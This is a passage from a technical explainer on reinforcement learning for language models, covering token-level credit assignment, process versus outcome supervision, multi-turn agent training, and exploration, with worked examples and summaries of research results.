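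They did test λ separately, on the Llama conversation model. The reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They again explain this by how concentrated the model's probabilities were. At each step after the first token, Llama put about 60 percent of the probability on the most likely token and more than 90 percent on the 16 most likely, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. This left little noise for the critic to remove, so its bias outweighed the benefit. The answers were also short, at about 60 tokens for the best-performing Llama model. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they receive a score, so the trade-off between noise and bias could be different for them.

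### Token credit from whole-answer preferences

A learner can also get token-level credit without a critic. The inventors of DPO derived it by treating each complete answer as a single arm of a bandit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it again with each token as an action. They start from the usual goal for chat models, a high reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for this goal, p*, satisfies

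$$\beta \log \frac{p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})$$

where r with the subscript t is any reward that arrives at token t, and V is the value of a prefix under the best policy, with the penalty included. The right-hand side is the change in value from Ana's problem, and the left-hand side requires only the probabilities of two models. If β is 0.1 and training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token's credit is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. If training lowers the probability to 0.05, the credit is −0.14.

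When we add these credits over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt also cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. Preferences between whole answers are therefore enough, in principle, to train a policy that contains a credit for every token.

But the equation holds only for the best policy. From a limited set of preferences, the learner gets information about the totals of the answers in that set, and how each total is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The model gave low credit to the wrong salary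 and position, and much the same credit as before to the other words. This example does not show how often the credit is right. Rafailov and colleagues also leave open whether DPO performs better than a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, combined the two. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization, trains a model with DPO and then runs PPO with the DPO credits as token rewards, adding a small reward model's score at the end of the answer. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Their method won 27.0 percent of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 19.5 percent for PPO with an ordinary reward model and 17.4 percent for DPO.

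The most informative part of the study changed only the timing of the rewards. The win rate was 27.0 percent with a reward at every token, 23.8 percent when the same rewards came at the end of each sentence, and 21.1 percent when they all came at the end of the answer. The total reward for each answer was the same in all three cases, so the exact policy gradient was too. The earlier rewards must have helped by reducing noise or making PPO's value estimates less biased.

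In another variant that also supports this, Zhong and colleagues kept the DPO rewards at every token but subtracted their sum at the last one, so that the total equaled the reward model's score. The win rate was 27.5 percent. The DPO rewards thus helped because they arrived early, and their effect on which answers scored highest contributed very little.

Zhong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for token rewards. If the vocabulary has 10 tokens and answers are 5 tokens long, a learner that receives only total scores may have to try all 100,000 answers to find the best one. If the learner receives the log-probability that an ideal model gives to each token, and that model gives the best answer a probability of at least 0.1, it needs at most 100 tries. This comparison overstates the practical advantage, because a neural network generalises from one answer to similar ones, so it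 doesn't need to try them all. Real token rewards are also imperfect estimates, which DPO derives from the same kind of whole-answer preferences.

The method still matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, which is a considerable practical gain. The main comparison shows that token rewards can fix some of PPO's weaknesses. It does not show that the result is better than RLOO, the simpler whole-text method, because RLOO was not included.

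### Better critics for long reasoning

A critic's task is hard because the prefix contains neither the correct answer nor information about how the current policy tends to continue. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, provide both by giving the critic other attempts at the same problem, each marked as a pass or a fail. If several passing attempts at Ana's problem contain "14 × 3 = 42", a critic with those attempts in its input can identify "52" as a probable slip. The policy never receives these attempts, so it can still work without them after training.

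The critic must not have access to the outcome of the attempt it is evaluating. When Manvi and colleagues included the attempt and its reward in the critic's input, the critic repeated the reward at every token. Its training error fell to zero, but its values did not distinguish between tokens.

The accuracy test used 16 attempts, with the model continuing eight times from each of nine points in every attempt. In the first third of an attempt, an ordinary critic's squared error was 0.17 and the new critic's was 0.08. In the middle third, the errors were 0.29 and 0.12. Adding examples brought diminishing returns, with each doubling reducing the critic's prediction loss by about 10 percent.

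The values changed at recognisable points in individual solutions. In one, the value fell when the model wrote that cos β − sin β was 1/2 instead of 0, before it gave its final answer. In another, the value rose when the model withdrew a wrong answer and wrote the correct one. GRPO would have given each of these steps the same credit as the rest of its solution.

Manvi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2025 (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH-500 (a selection from the MATH problems), and GSM8K.

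| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| PPO, critic with other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

With an ordinary critic, training went better when PPO relied on the critic less, which agrees with the result of Ahmadian and colleagues. With the more accurate critic, training went better when PPO relied on it more. Both studies therefore fit the view that token-level credit is only as accurate as the value estimates behind it, and that the critics of 2024 were not good enough to rely on.

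The comparison with GRPO is less even than it looks in the table. Manvi and colleagues had already trained the critic on a large collection of problems with 32 scored attempts each, and the critic also used other scored attempts when it evaluated the 1,024. GRPO had no such preparation. The fairest comparison is between the two critics at λ = 0, which learned from the same collection, and there the difference on AIME was nearly 18 points. The evidence so far comes from one small model, on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards, and the critic stayed fixed during a single short round of training. In a longer run, developers would have to update the critic as the policy changed. Like GRPO, the method also needs several scored attempts at the same input, so it does not suit ratings from users who each see one output.

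### Grading each step or only the outcome

Developers can also pay people to grade every step of a solution instead of estimating values. This is called process supervision, while outcome supervision grades only the final result. Step grades are expensive, so some developers generate them automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), examines in theory whether step grades are necessary and which automatic substitute is safe.

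Rewarding each step with the change in value it produces is safe, but rewarding it with the value itself can lead training to a worse solution. Suppose a model can choose an easy approach that always earns 0.6, or a hard one that could earn 1 but on which it currently always fails. It picks each half the time, so its expected score, the value at the start, is 0.3. If the reward for each step is the value it leads to, the easy approach earns 0.6 for the choice and 0.6 for the result, or 1.2 in total. The hard approach, done properly, earns 0 for the choice and 1 for the result, so training would settle on the easy approach. If the reward is the change in value, the easy approach earns 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 and the hard one earns −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, so training favors the better solution. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in value under any policy preserves the best policy, and that rewarding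 the value itself can change which policy is best.

Their main theorem concerns a fixed collection of n trajectories, each with only a total score. A learner looks for step rewards whose sums match these totals as closely as possible, then uses them to predict the expected reward of some other policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

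where H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be the true one. With this conversion, a learner can apply methods designed for step rewards to data that contain only outcomes.

C describes coverage, or how well the collected data represent what π would do. For each state and action, we divide how often π takes that action in that state by how often this happens in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a game has 100 rounds with two moves each, and the state is the round number. If the data come from a player who moves at random and π always moves left, C is 2. The ratio for a whole trajectory is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, because a random player would almost never move left 100 times in a row. The theorem shows that C is enough for outcome supervision, which had seemed to depend on the much larger trajectory ratio.

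This is surprising, because errors in individual rewards can cancel in the total. The learned rewards might add up to 0.3 too much before some state and 0.3 too little after it. But if several beginnings lead to that state and several endings follow it, the totals can match for every combination only if all the beginnings are off by the same amount and all the endings by the opposite amount. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that combines these beginnings and endings in different proportions.

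The argument largely fails for text. When the state is the prefix, different beginnings never lead to the same state. The last prefix and the last token together are the whole text, so C becomes as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. If π makes each of 100 tokens twice as probable as it was when the data were collected, C is 2¹⁰⁰ again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for the usual token-level description. Their guarantee is far more useful for robots and other systems that can reach the same state by different routes.

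They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms, not from missing information in outcome scores. The critic model of Manvi and colleagues is consistent with this, since it learned token-level values from passes and fails alone. But the theorem assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. A human grader can also mark a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, which the outcome score does not record.

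The theorem also does not determine which method learns faster. It covers data already collected, while PPO and GRPO generate new texts as the policy changes. It also ignores factors that grow as a power of the length. To keep the error bound constant, n has to grow with H³, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 requires a million times as many trajectories, even if C stays the same. The bound is too loose to predict whether step grades or outcome scores would improve a model more when it trains on a thousand attempts.

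## When earlier outputs change later inputs: conversations and tool use

The contextual bandit assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, unaffected by what the generator writes. This assumption suits a website that translates one product title after another, but not a support chat, where the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, or a coding agent, whose next error message depends on the change it just made to the program.

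### A question that pays off later

Suppose a customer writes, "The export doesn't work." The assistant can immediately suggest the most common fix, or it can ask which file format the customer needs. Customers rate each reply as it arrives. Suggesting the fix gets an average rating of 0.6 and solves the problem half the time. Asking the question gets an average of 0.3 because it doesn't yet solve the problem, but after the customer answers, the assistant solves it 90 percent of the time.

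Suppose the assistant currently asks in half of all conversations, and a single logit controls how often it asks. For a bandit learner trained on the immediate ratings, the gradient for this logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075, so the assistant learns to ask less. For a learner trained on final success, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1, so the assistant learns to ask more. With enough training, the assistant trained on immediate ratings solves 50 percent of the problems, and the one trained on final success solves 90 percent.

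Adding up the ratings over the conversation is not a reliable remedy. If the answer that follows the question earns another 0.6, the total of 0.9 does favour asking, but an assistant that asked ten questions in a row would collect 3 points. Training on final success has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the customer's time. If each extra turn carries a penalty of c, asking is worthwhile only when 0.9 − c is more than 0.5, so c has to be below 0.4. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to draw information out of users, using a reward that measures how much of the needed answer the conversation covered and subtracts a fixed penalty per turn.

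More careful raters would not solve the problem either. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that a rater comparing a direct answer with a question cannot tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and how the assistant uses the reply. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplied code at once, with unrequested steps such as removing common words, while another first asked about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code. A test of correctness gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher only when Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns and scored the whole conversation.

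The figure of 90 percent also depends on the assistant's later behaviour. If the assistant ignored the customer's reply about the file format, asking would achieve nothing, so training the second turn can change which first turn is best. Training on a fixed set of inputs doesn't capture this dependence. Conversations recorded with an assistant that never asks questions contain no replies to questions, so a model trained on them never practises using such replies. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this problem covariate shift, because the model trains on conversation histories containing another model's replies but in use meets histories containing its own. The problem resembles exposure bias, but it occurs across turns rather than tokens.

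### The partially observable decision process

The customer's file format affects what will happen, but the assistant can't see it. A partially observable Markov decision process represents this by extending an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of observations o and the probability of each observation in each state. In every turn, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action a based on everything it has observed and done so far. The hidden state then changes from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent may receive a reward.

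*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chat. Each simulated conversation has a hidden intent, such as making a text more concise. The simulated user and the AI judges know the intent, but the assistant has to infer it from the messages. The user acts as the transition rule, because the next state depends on how the user reacts. For an agent that searches the web, the hidden state includes the pages it has not yet opened.

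Gao and colleagues model conversations as an ordinary Markov decision process with no hidden state. The state is the whole transcript, and the user's next message is a random transition. A model with hidden states can assign the same probability to every conversation, but it shows more directly why a question can be valuable, since the reply reveals part of the hidden state.

In a survey of agent training, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare the one-step problem with the agent's problem part by part:

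| | One response to one prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, and the episode ends after the response | A changing world, of which the model observes part |
| Action | A text | A text, a tool call or a move in the environment |
| Transition | Certain, straight to the end | Can be random, and depends on state and action |
| Reward | One score for the text | A reward for completing the task, sometimes also for steps |
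| Objective | Expected score | Expected discounted sum of rewards |

The survey draws some distinctions too sharply. It defines text actions as ones that leave the environment unchanged, unlike tool calls and moves, but a clarifying question is text and still affects what the customer writes next. Agent tasks also don't require random transitions. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines its tasks with deterministic ones. Even if a website always returns the same page for the same click, the click determines which page the agent sees next.

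The model receives no outside input while generating a turn, so treating the whole turn as one choice is still equivalent to treating each token as a separate choice. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats each complete turn as one action.

### One score per episode is still enough

Training on final success might seem to require a model of how customers reply, since their replies help determine the outcome. In fact, the learner needs no such model. Let h with the subscript t be everything the agent has seen and written before it acts in turn t. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is then

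$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(o_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The parameters θ appear only in the policy's terms, so when we take the logarithm, the gradient of every environment term is zero. By the same steps as for a single text,

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big]$$

The customers' behaviour affects how often each conversation occurs, but the samples already reflect this, so the learner doesn't need the probabilities. The estimate is right on average even if the environment is random and partly hidden. Xi and colleagues start from this formula, with one outcome reward between 0 and 1 for the whole interaction.

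In the support chat, when the assistant asks half the time, the log-probability of asking has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the logit, and the log-probability of answering has a slope of −0.5.

| Conversation | Probability | Reward | Reward × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, problem solved | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Answers, not solved | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, problem solved | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asks, not solved | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

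The average of the last column is 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, the gradient calculated earlier. The learner needed only the final result of each conversation, not the success rates of 50 and 90 percent.

The sum in the formula covers only what the policy wrote. A training program has to keep user messages and tool output in the model's input but leave them out of the loss. *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mask that is 1 for the agent's tokens and 0 for all others, and *MIMESIS* (2026) also excludes user and tool text. Without the mask, the program would also train the model to imitate the customers in successful conversations. That extra term would not average to zero, because the customers' words don't come from the policy.

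Developers can reuse algorithms written for single responses. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each trajectory into separate calls to the model, each with its input, its output and a reward. If every call receives the final reward, the contributions of the calls add up to the formula above, so the code can be the same as for a bandit problem. The training is still multi-turn because the inputs come from the current policy's own interactions and the reward measures their outcome.

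An agent can learn a great deal from one score per episode. In *DeltaTTG*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. They used GRPO, which gave every token in an episode the same advantage. The model's success rate rose from 31 to 81 percent on the familiar test set and from 24 to 72 percent on the unfamiliar one. GRPO departs from the exact formula by clipping and by dividing by the standard deviation, but it still assigned credit using only final outcomes.

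### What long interactions cost

A developer who trains on single responses can store 10,000 prompts and use them throughout training. In multi-turn training, the inputs depend on the policy, so each update needs new interactions. Methods that compare several attempts at one task also have to return the environment to the same starting point. Gao and colleagues note that this is trivial for text, because a program can feed the same partial conversation to the model again and let a simulated user continue. Xi and colleagues had to build a function that restores each web server to its initial state after every episode. Developers can't return a real customer, like the shopper in Madrid, to the same starting point.

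Long interactions also make the gradient noisier. Suppose the support chat also includes 19 routine turns, each with its own logit and two equally likely wordings that don't affect success. With the overall success rate of 0.7 as a baseline, the decision to ask contributes a variance of 0.0425, and each routine turn adds 0.0525. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient's length takes about 425 conversations without the routine turns and about 10,400 with them. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) contrasts this kind of estimate, which gives every turn the same advantage, with one that uses a value function to give each turn its own. With exact values, the routine turns in the example would have advantages of zero and add no noise.

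*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with the number of turns. This growth has to stop when the score lies between 0 and 1, because the variance of such a score is at most 0.25. The paper's point about baselines is more convincing for these tasks. The average success rate at the start of a task is a reasonable baseline for one response but a poor one for the fifteenth turn, because by then the agent may have found the crucial document or deleted it.

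Ye and colleagues instead estimate progress at each step. They train a separate model on recorded trajectories to predict whether an agent will succeed and how many tokens it still has to write. If the estimate falls from 900 tokens to 600 after an action, that action counts as 300 tokens of progress. In successful episodes, actions that make progress get more of the credit, and in failed ones, actions that increase the remaining work get more of the blame. Training on one score reached success rates of 81 percent on ALFWorld's familiar set and 72 percent on its unfamiliar set, and estimating progress raised these to 92 and 88 percent.

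Limiting the number of turns is a simpler way to reduce noise. In a search task, Xi and colleagues found that an agent allowed 10 turns learned faster at first than one allowed 5, but its performance then collapsed. The 5-turn agent learned more steadily and levelled off. They attributed the collapse to noisy updates, poor credit assignment and useless habits, but did not separate these causes. Starting with few turns and raising the limit during training gave the best result. On a set of search benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.75 before training, 34.0 after ordinary training and 38.25 with the rising limit.

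### Single-turn and multi-turn training compared

Multi-turn training usually makes two changes at once, as it takes the earlier turns from the current model and rewards each reply for its later effects. Gao and colleagues tested these changes separately. Their method, REFUEL, stops a simulated conversation at a random turn, samples two replies, y and y′, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores them as R and R′. Training then adjusts the policy so that

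$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left( \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid h)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y' \mid h)}{p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid h)} \right) \approx R - R'$$

where η controls the size of the change. In the support chat, one branch might answer and the other ask. The difference between their final results would vary from pair to pair, but average 0.4 in favour of asking.

The experiment used Llama-3-8B as the assistant and Llama-3.1-70B as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained assistant's conversations with the original's on 500 test prompts. All four versions below used the same kind of update.

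| Turns trained | Who wrote the assistant's earlier turns | Wins at turn 1 (%) | Wins at turn 5 (%) | Average over 5 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Another model, in recorded data | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last only | The current model | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn | Another model, in recorded data | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn (REFUEL) | The current model | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

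On average, each change alone gained 2.7 points, and both together gained 5.1. By the fifth turn, REFUEL led the single-turn version by about 10 points, too large a gap to attribute to chance with 500 prompts. Most of that gain also appeared when only the last turn was trained on the model's own histories. At the first turn, the single-turn version led by 5 points, which is less certain but would fit REFUEL giving up some immediate quality for later turns.

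Gao and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with questions written in advance, so the assistant could no longer influence what the user asked. On the same dialogues, REFUEL won 79.6 percent of comparisons and the single-turn version won 70.4 percent. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the model's practice at continuing from its own earlier answers, rather than from steering the user. Training any turn on recorded histories won only 34.4 percent, so rewarding later effects is not always safe when the histories come from another model.

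Shani and colleagues studied a task with more hidden information. A teacher model explained a topic to a simulated student without knowing how the student preferred to learn, such as through discussions or practical activities. In the single-turn version, an AI judge compared two replies at the same point in a conversation, considering their likely effect on the rest of it. In the multi-turn version, the judge compared complete conversations. Both versions trained a reward model on the judge's preferences, then trained the teacher on the reward model's scores. In 1,000 test conversations, the judge preferred the multi-turn teacher to the single-turn one 55 percent of the time when the models had 770 million parameters, and 82 percent when they had 3 billion.

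To test whether the single-turn judge simply couldn't foresee what would happen, Shani and colleagues added a version that continued the conversation after each reply and let the judge compare the outcomes. The multi-turn teacher still won 59 percent of comparisons with this version, as scored by a smaller judge. The researchers suggest that the recorded outcomes became outdated as the teacher changed during training. These results are weak evidence about human learners because the student was simulated and, in the main comparison, the final judge was the same model that had supplied the training preferences.

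Suh and colleagues found that multi-turn training can also be worse than single-turn training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two ways, both with GRPO and the same AI judges. In single-turn training, the model wrote the next reply at each point in real conversations between people and chatbots, and the judges scored each reply. In multi-turn training, the model talked to a simulated user for up to five turns and received one score for the conversation. Some simulators were ordinary language models instructed to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on what real users had written.

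On WildBench, a test based on 1,024 real conversations, the single-turn assistant won 57 to 63 percent of comparisons with assistants trained on role-playing users. Against the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, it won 49 percent, effectively a tie. WildBench favours single-turn training because each assistant writes only one reply to a fixed history. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator consistently scored slightly higher than the single-turn one, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

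These results follow because the policy gradient estimate is unbiased for success with the users in training. If those users are unrealistic, it improves the assistant for the wrong environment. Suh and colleagues describe role-playing models as too cooperative and predictable, whereas people withhold information, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. In their study with 283 people, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 58 percent of comparisons, while the one trained on a role-playing user won 51 percent, no better than chance. The study did not include the single-turn assistant, so it does not show which kind of training people would prefer.

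Wu and colleagues also trained a Llama model to choose replies that led to better simulated conversations, then tested it with 201 people, who wrote documents with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model than with the original, and participants took 10.4 percent less time. Because the study compared the trained model only with these two alternatives, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking beyond the next turn. On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent before training. It also answered clear questions directly less often, 72 percent of the time instead of 90, so this kind of training may make a model ask too many questions.

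### When the one-step model is close enough

Some tasks take several turns but still suit a bandit learner. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write a program, read its test results and try again. It treats this task as one-step recoverable, meaning a model can write a correct program in the next turn however bad the previous one was. An early mistake then has little lasting effect, so the learner can focus on making the next program as good as possible.

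*COBALT* first records another model's attempts, including the programs and their test results. It cuts these records into partial histories, uses them as fixed inputs, and rewards the model being trained for the next program it writes. This restores the stored set of inputs that multi-turn training had lost. The method ignores the new program's effect on later turns, but a theoretical bound limits how much performance this loses compared with full multi-turn training. The bound grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the guarantee is strongest for short interactions.

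The support chat is not recoverable in this way, because after a wrong first answer the assistant still doesn't know the file format, and a better-written second answer won't supply it. Nor can an agent that has deleted the customer's only copy of a file restore it in the next turn. A bandit learner is therefore a reasonable choice for repeated attempts at a fully specified problem, but risky when the agent has to gather information or can make changes it can't undo.

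## Exploration and exploitation: the problem both share

The learner sees scores only for the outputs it chose, whether a score covers one translation or a whole support chat. Suppose a learner chooses between two Spanish titles for the same phone case on a shopping website. Title A satisfies 60 percent of shoppers and title B satisfies 80 percent, but the learner doesn't have these figures. It shows each title once, then always shows the one with the better average. With probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, A's first shopper is satisfied and B's is not. B's average is then zero and A's can never fall that low, so the learner never shows B again.

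The website's regret, the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice, adds up over T rounds to

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r^* - r(y_t) \big)$$

where r* is the average reward of the best option and r(y_t) is the average reward of the option chosen in round t. A website stuck with title A has a regret of 0.2 per visit, or about 2,000 satisfied shoppers over 10,000 visits.

Showing the title that looks best so far is exploitation, and showing another one to learn more about it is exploration. A learner with full information can score both titles without showing either, so it doesn't need to explore. With bandit feedback, the learner can only find out about an uncertain option by choosing it, and some of these choices will turn out worse than the safe one. Regret includes the reward lost on such trials as well as the reward lost by never trying something better.

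### Three classical strategies

Epsilon-greedy picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the best average. With ε = 0.1, the website would keep collecting evidence about B, but it would also show the worse title on at least 5 percent of visits forever. Programmers therefore often lower ε over time.

The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with fewer trials. In the best-known version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number that went to that option. Suppose that after 100 visits, A averages 0.6 over 90 showings and B averages 0.5 over 10. A's total is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B's is 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the website shows B next.

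Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each option's true average. In each round it draws one value from every distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. After 90 showings, A's draws would lie close to 0.6, while B's would vary widely, so the website would often show B until it had collected more data on it.

These methods work well for two titles, but when text generation is treated as a bandit problem, every possible string is an arm, and there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, and a computer that had tried a billion strings per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Epsilon-greedy would explore by picking a string at random. Even if a sentence had a billion acceptable translations, the chance of picking one would be 1 in 10⁸⁵. Thompson sampling has the same problem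 if it keeps a separate distribution for each string. There are so many untried strings that some will almost certainly get a higher draw than any string already tried, so the method would keep picking untried strings at random.

All three fail because their standard forms treat the arms as unrelated. A good rating for "The house is small" would not change their estimate for "The house is little".

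### Exploring by sampling from the model

A pretrained generator already gives most of its probability to sensible text. Developers therefore let it explore by sampling, and policy gradient methods need these samples anyway. The spread of the model's probabilities determines how much it explores, and developers can adjust the spread with a temperature τ:

$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(o_w/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(o_v/\tau)}$$

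Here o_w is the logit of token w. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. The effect compounds over a text. With twenty such choices, the model picks the more probable token every time in 12 percent of texts at τ = 1, in 0.3 percent at τ = 2 and in 78 percent at τ = 0.5.

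This kind of exploration finds only what the model already writes now and then. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 7.7 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.0008 percent for p = 0.000001. At the lower probability, a developer would need about 125,000 groups of eight to expect a single success.

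A group of eight answers that all fail contributes nothing in GRPO, because every answer's reward equals the group's average and its advantage is 0. If each answer succeeds with probability p = 0.01, this happens in 92 percent of groups. Using a baseline from other questions would push the model away from the eight failed answers, but would give little indication of which other answers to try.

Partial credit can make rare successes easier to reach. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. A complete solution then has a probability of about one in a million. If the reward counts the correct steps before the first mistake, 90 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one with a correct first step, so learning can start there. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training on sparse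 rewards could not take a model beyond what it already sampled, but a sufficiently dense and accurate reward, which few real tasks have, taught it behaviour that had almost no probability at the start.

### A contest that counted the cost of learning

Most experiments measure a system after training, so bad outputs produced during training don't affect its results. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest that included them in the evaluation, set up by Amazon and Heidelberg University for the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Systems trained mainly on news and parliamentary text had to translate 1,297,974 German product descriptions into English, one at a time. After each translation, a server returned a sentence-level BLEU score between 0 and 1, and only then released the next sentence. No system could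 get a second score for the same request.

Amazon's editors had rewritten the reference translations for customers, expanding abbreviations and dropping irrelevant details, so even a faithful translation could score badly. The table gives the total reward over the whole sequence for some of the systems that finished.

| System | Total reward | Average per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the German text | 64,482 | 0.05 |
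| Statistical, fixed | 229,622 | 0.177 |
| Statistical, best learner | 225,535 | 0.174 |
| Neural, fixed | 222,066 | 0.171 |
| Neural, learning | 237,663 | 0.183 |
| Neural, learning with average-reward baseline | 212,703 | 0.164 |
| Neural, extra training on similar text | 248,333 | 0.191 |
| Neural, trained on the hidden references | 780,580 | 0.601 |

Only one learner, from the University of Maryland, earned more reward than the fixed version of the same system, by 7 percent. It hardly used the scores and trained instead on the sentences in ordinary translation data that were most similar to the German product text. The neural learner with the average-reward baseline did worse than its fixed version here, although that baseline had helped a lot in Kreutzer's simulations.

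Part of the difficulty is that a learner has to sample its translations, while a fixed system can always submit its best guess. The neural learners therefore lowered their sampling temperature by 1 percent per sentence after the first 700,000 sentences. At that rate, the temperature falls to a hundredth of its starting value within about 460 sentences, so the learners explored for roughly the first half of the contest and then almost stopped exploring.

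The organisers also measured regret against the system trained on the hidden references. The fixed neural system had a regret of 0.430 per sentence, and the best learner had 0.418. These figures probably overstate how much improvement was possible, because the comparison system had trained on the references for the same sentences it then translated.

A team from the French laboratory LIMSI built a second version of its system, adapted with the help of the scores, and used UCB1 to choose between the original and the adapted version for translating each sentence. This gave the bandit problem two arms instead of 10⁹⁴. The published totals cover only completed runs and do not include this one, so they don't show how well it worked.

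### Does the reward matter at all?

A model that explores by sampling mostly produces outputs to which it already assigns high probability. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that training therefore mainly makes those outputs even more probable, whatever the reward. They called this the peakiness effect.

The effect appears even when every output earns the same reward. Suppose the weak translation system, which writes "The horse is small" with probability 0.6, receives a reward of 1 for every translation, with no baseline. The logit of the horse sentence rises by 0.4 when the system writes it and falls by 0.6 when it writes anything else. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. But six steps in ten raise the logit, and any output that gains probability is more likely to be sampled again. Over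 many steps, random sampling tends to concentrate the probability on a few outputs, usually ones that were probable at the start.

Choshen and colleagues first simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation system. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for each of the ten initially most probable tokens and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps, which they estimated to be the length of real training. In about half of the cases where the real system's first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside the top three.

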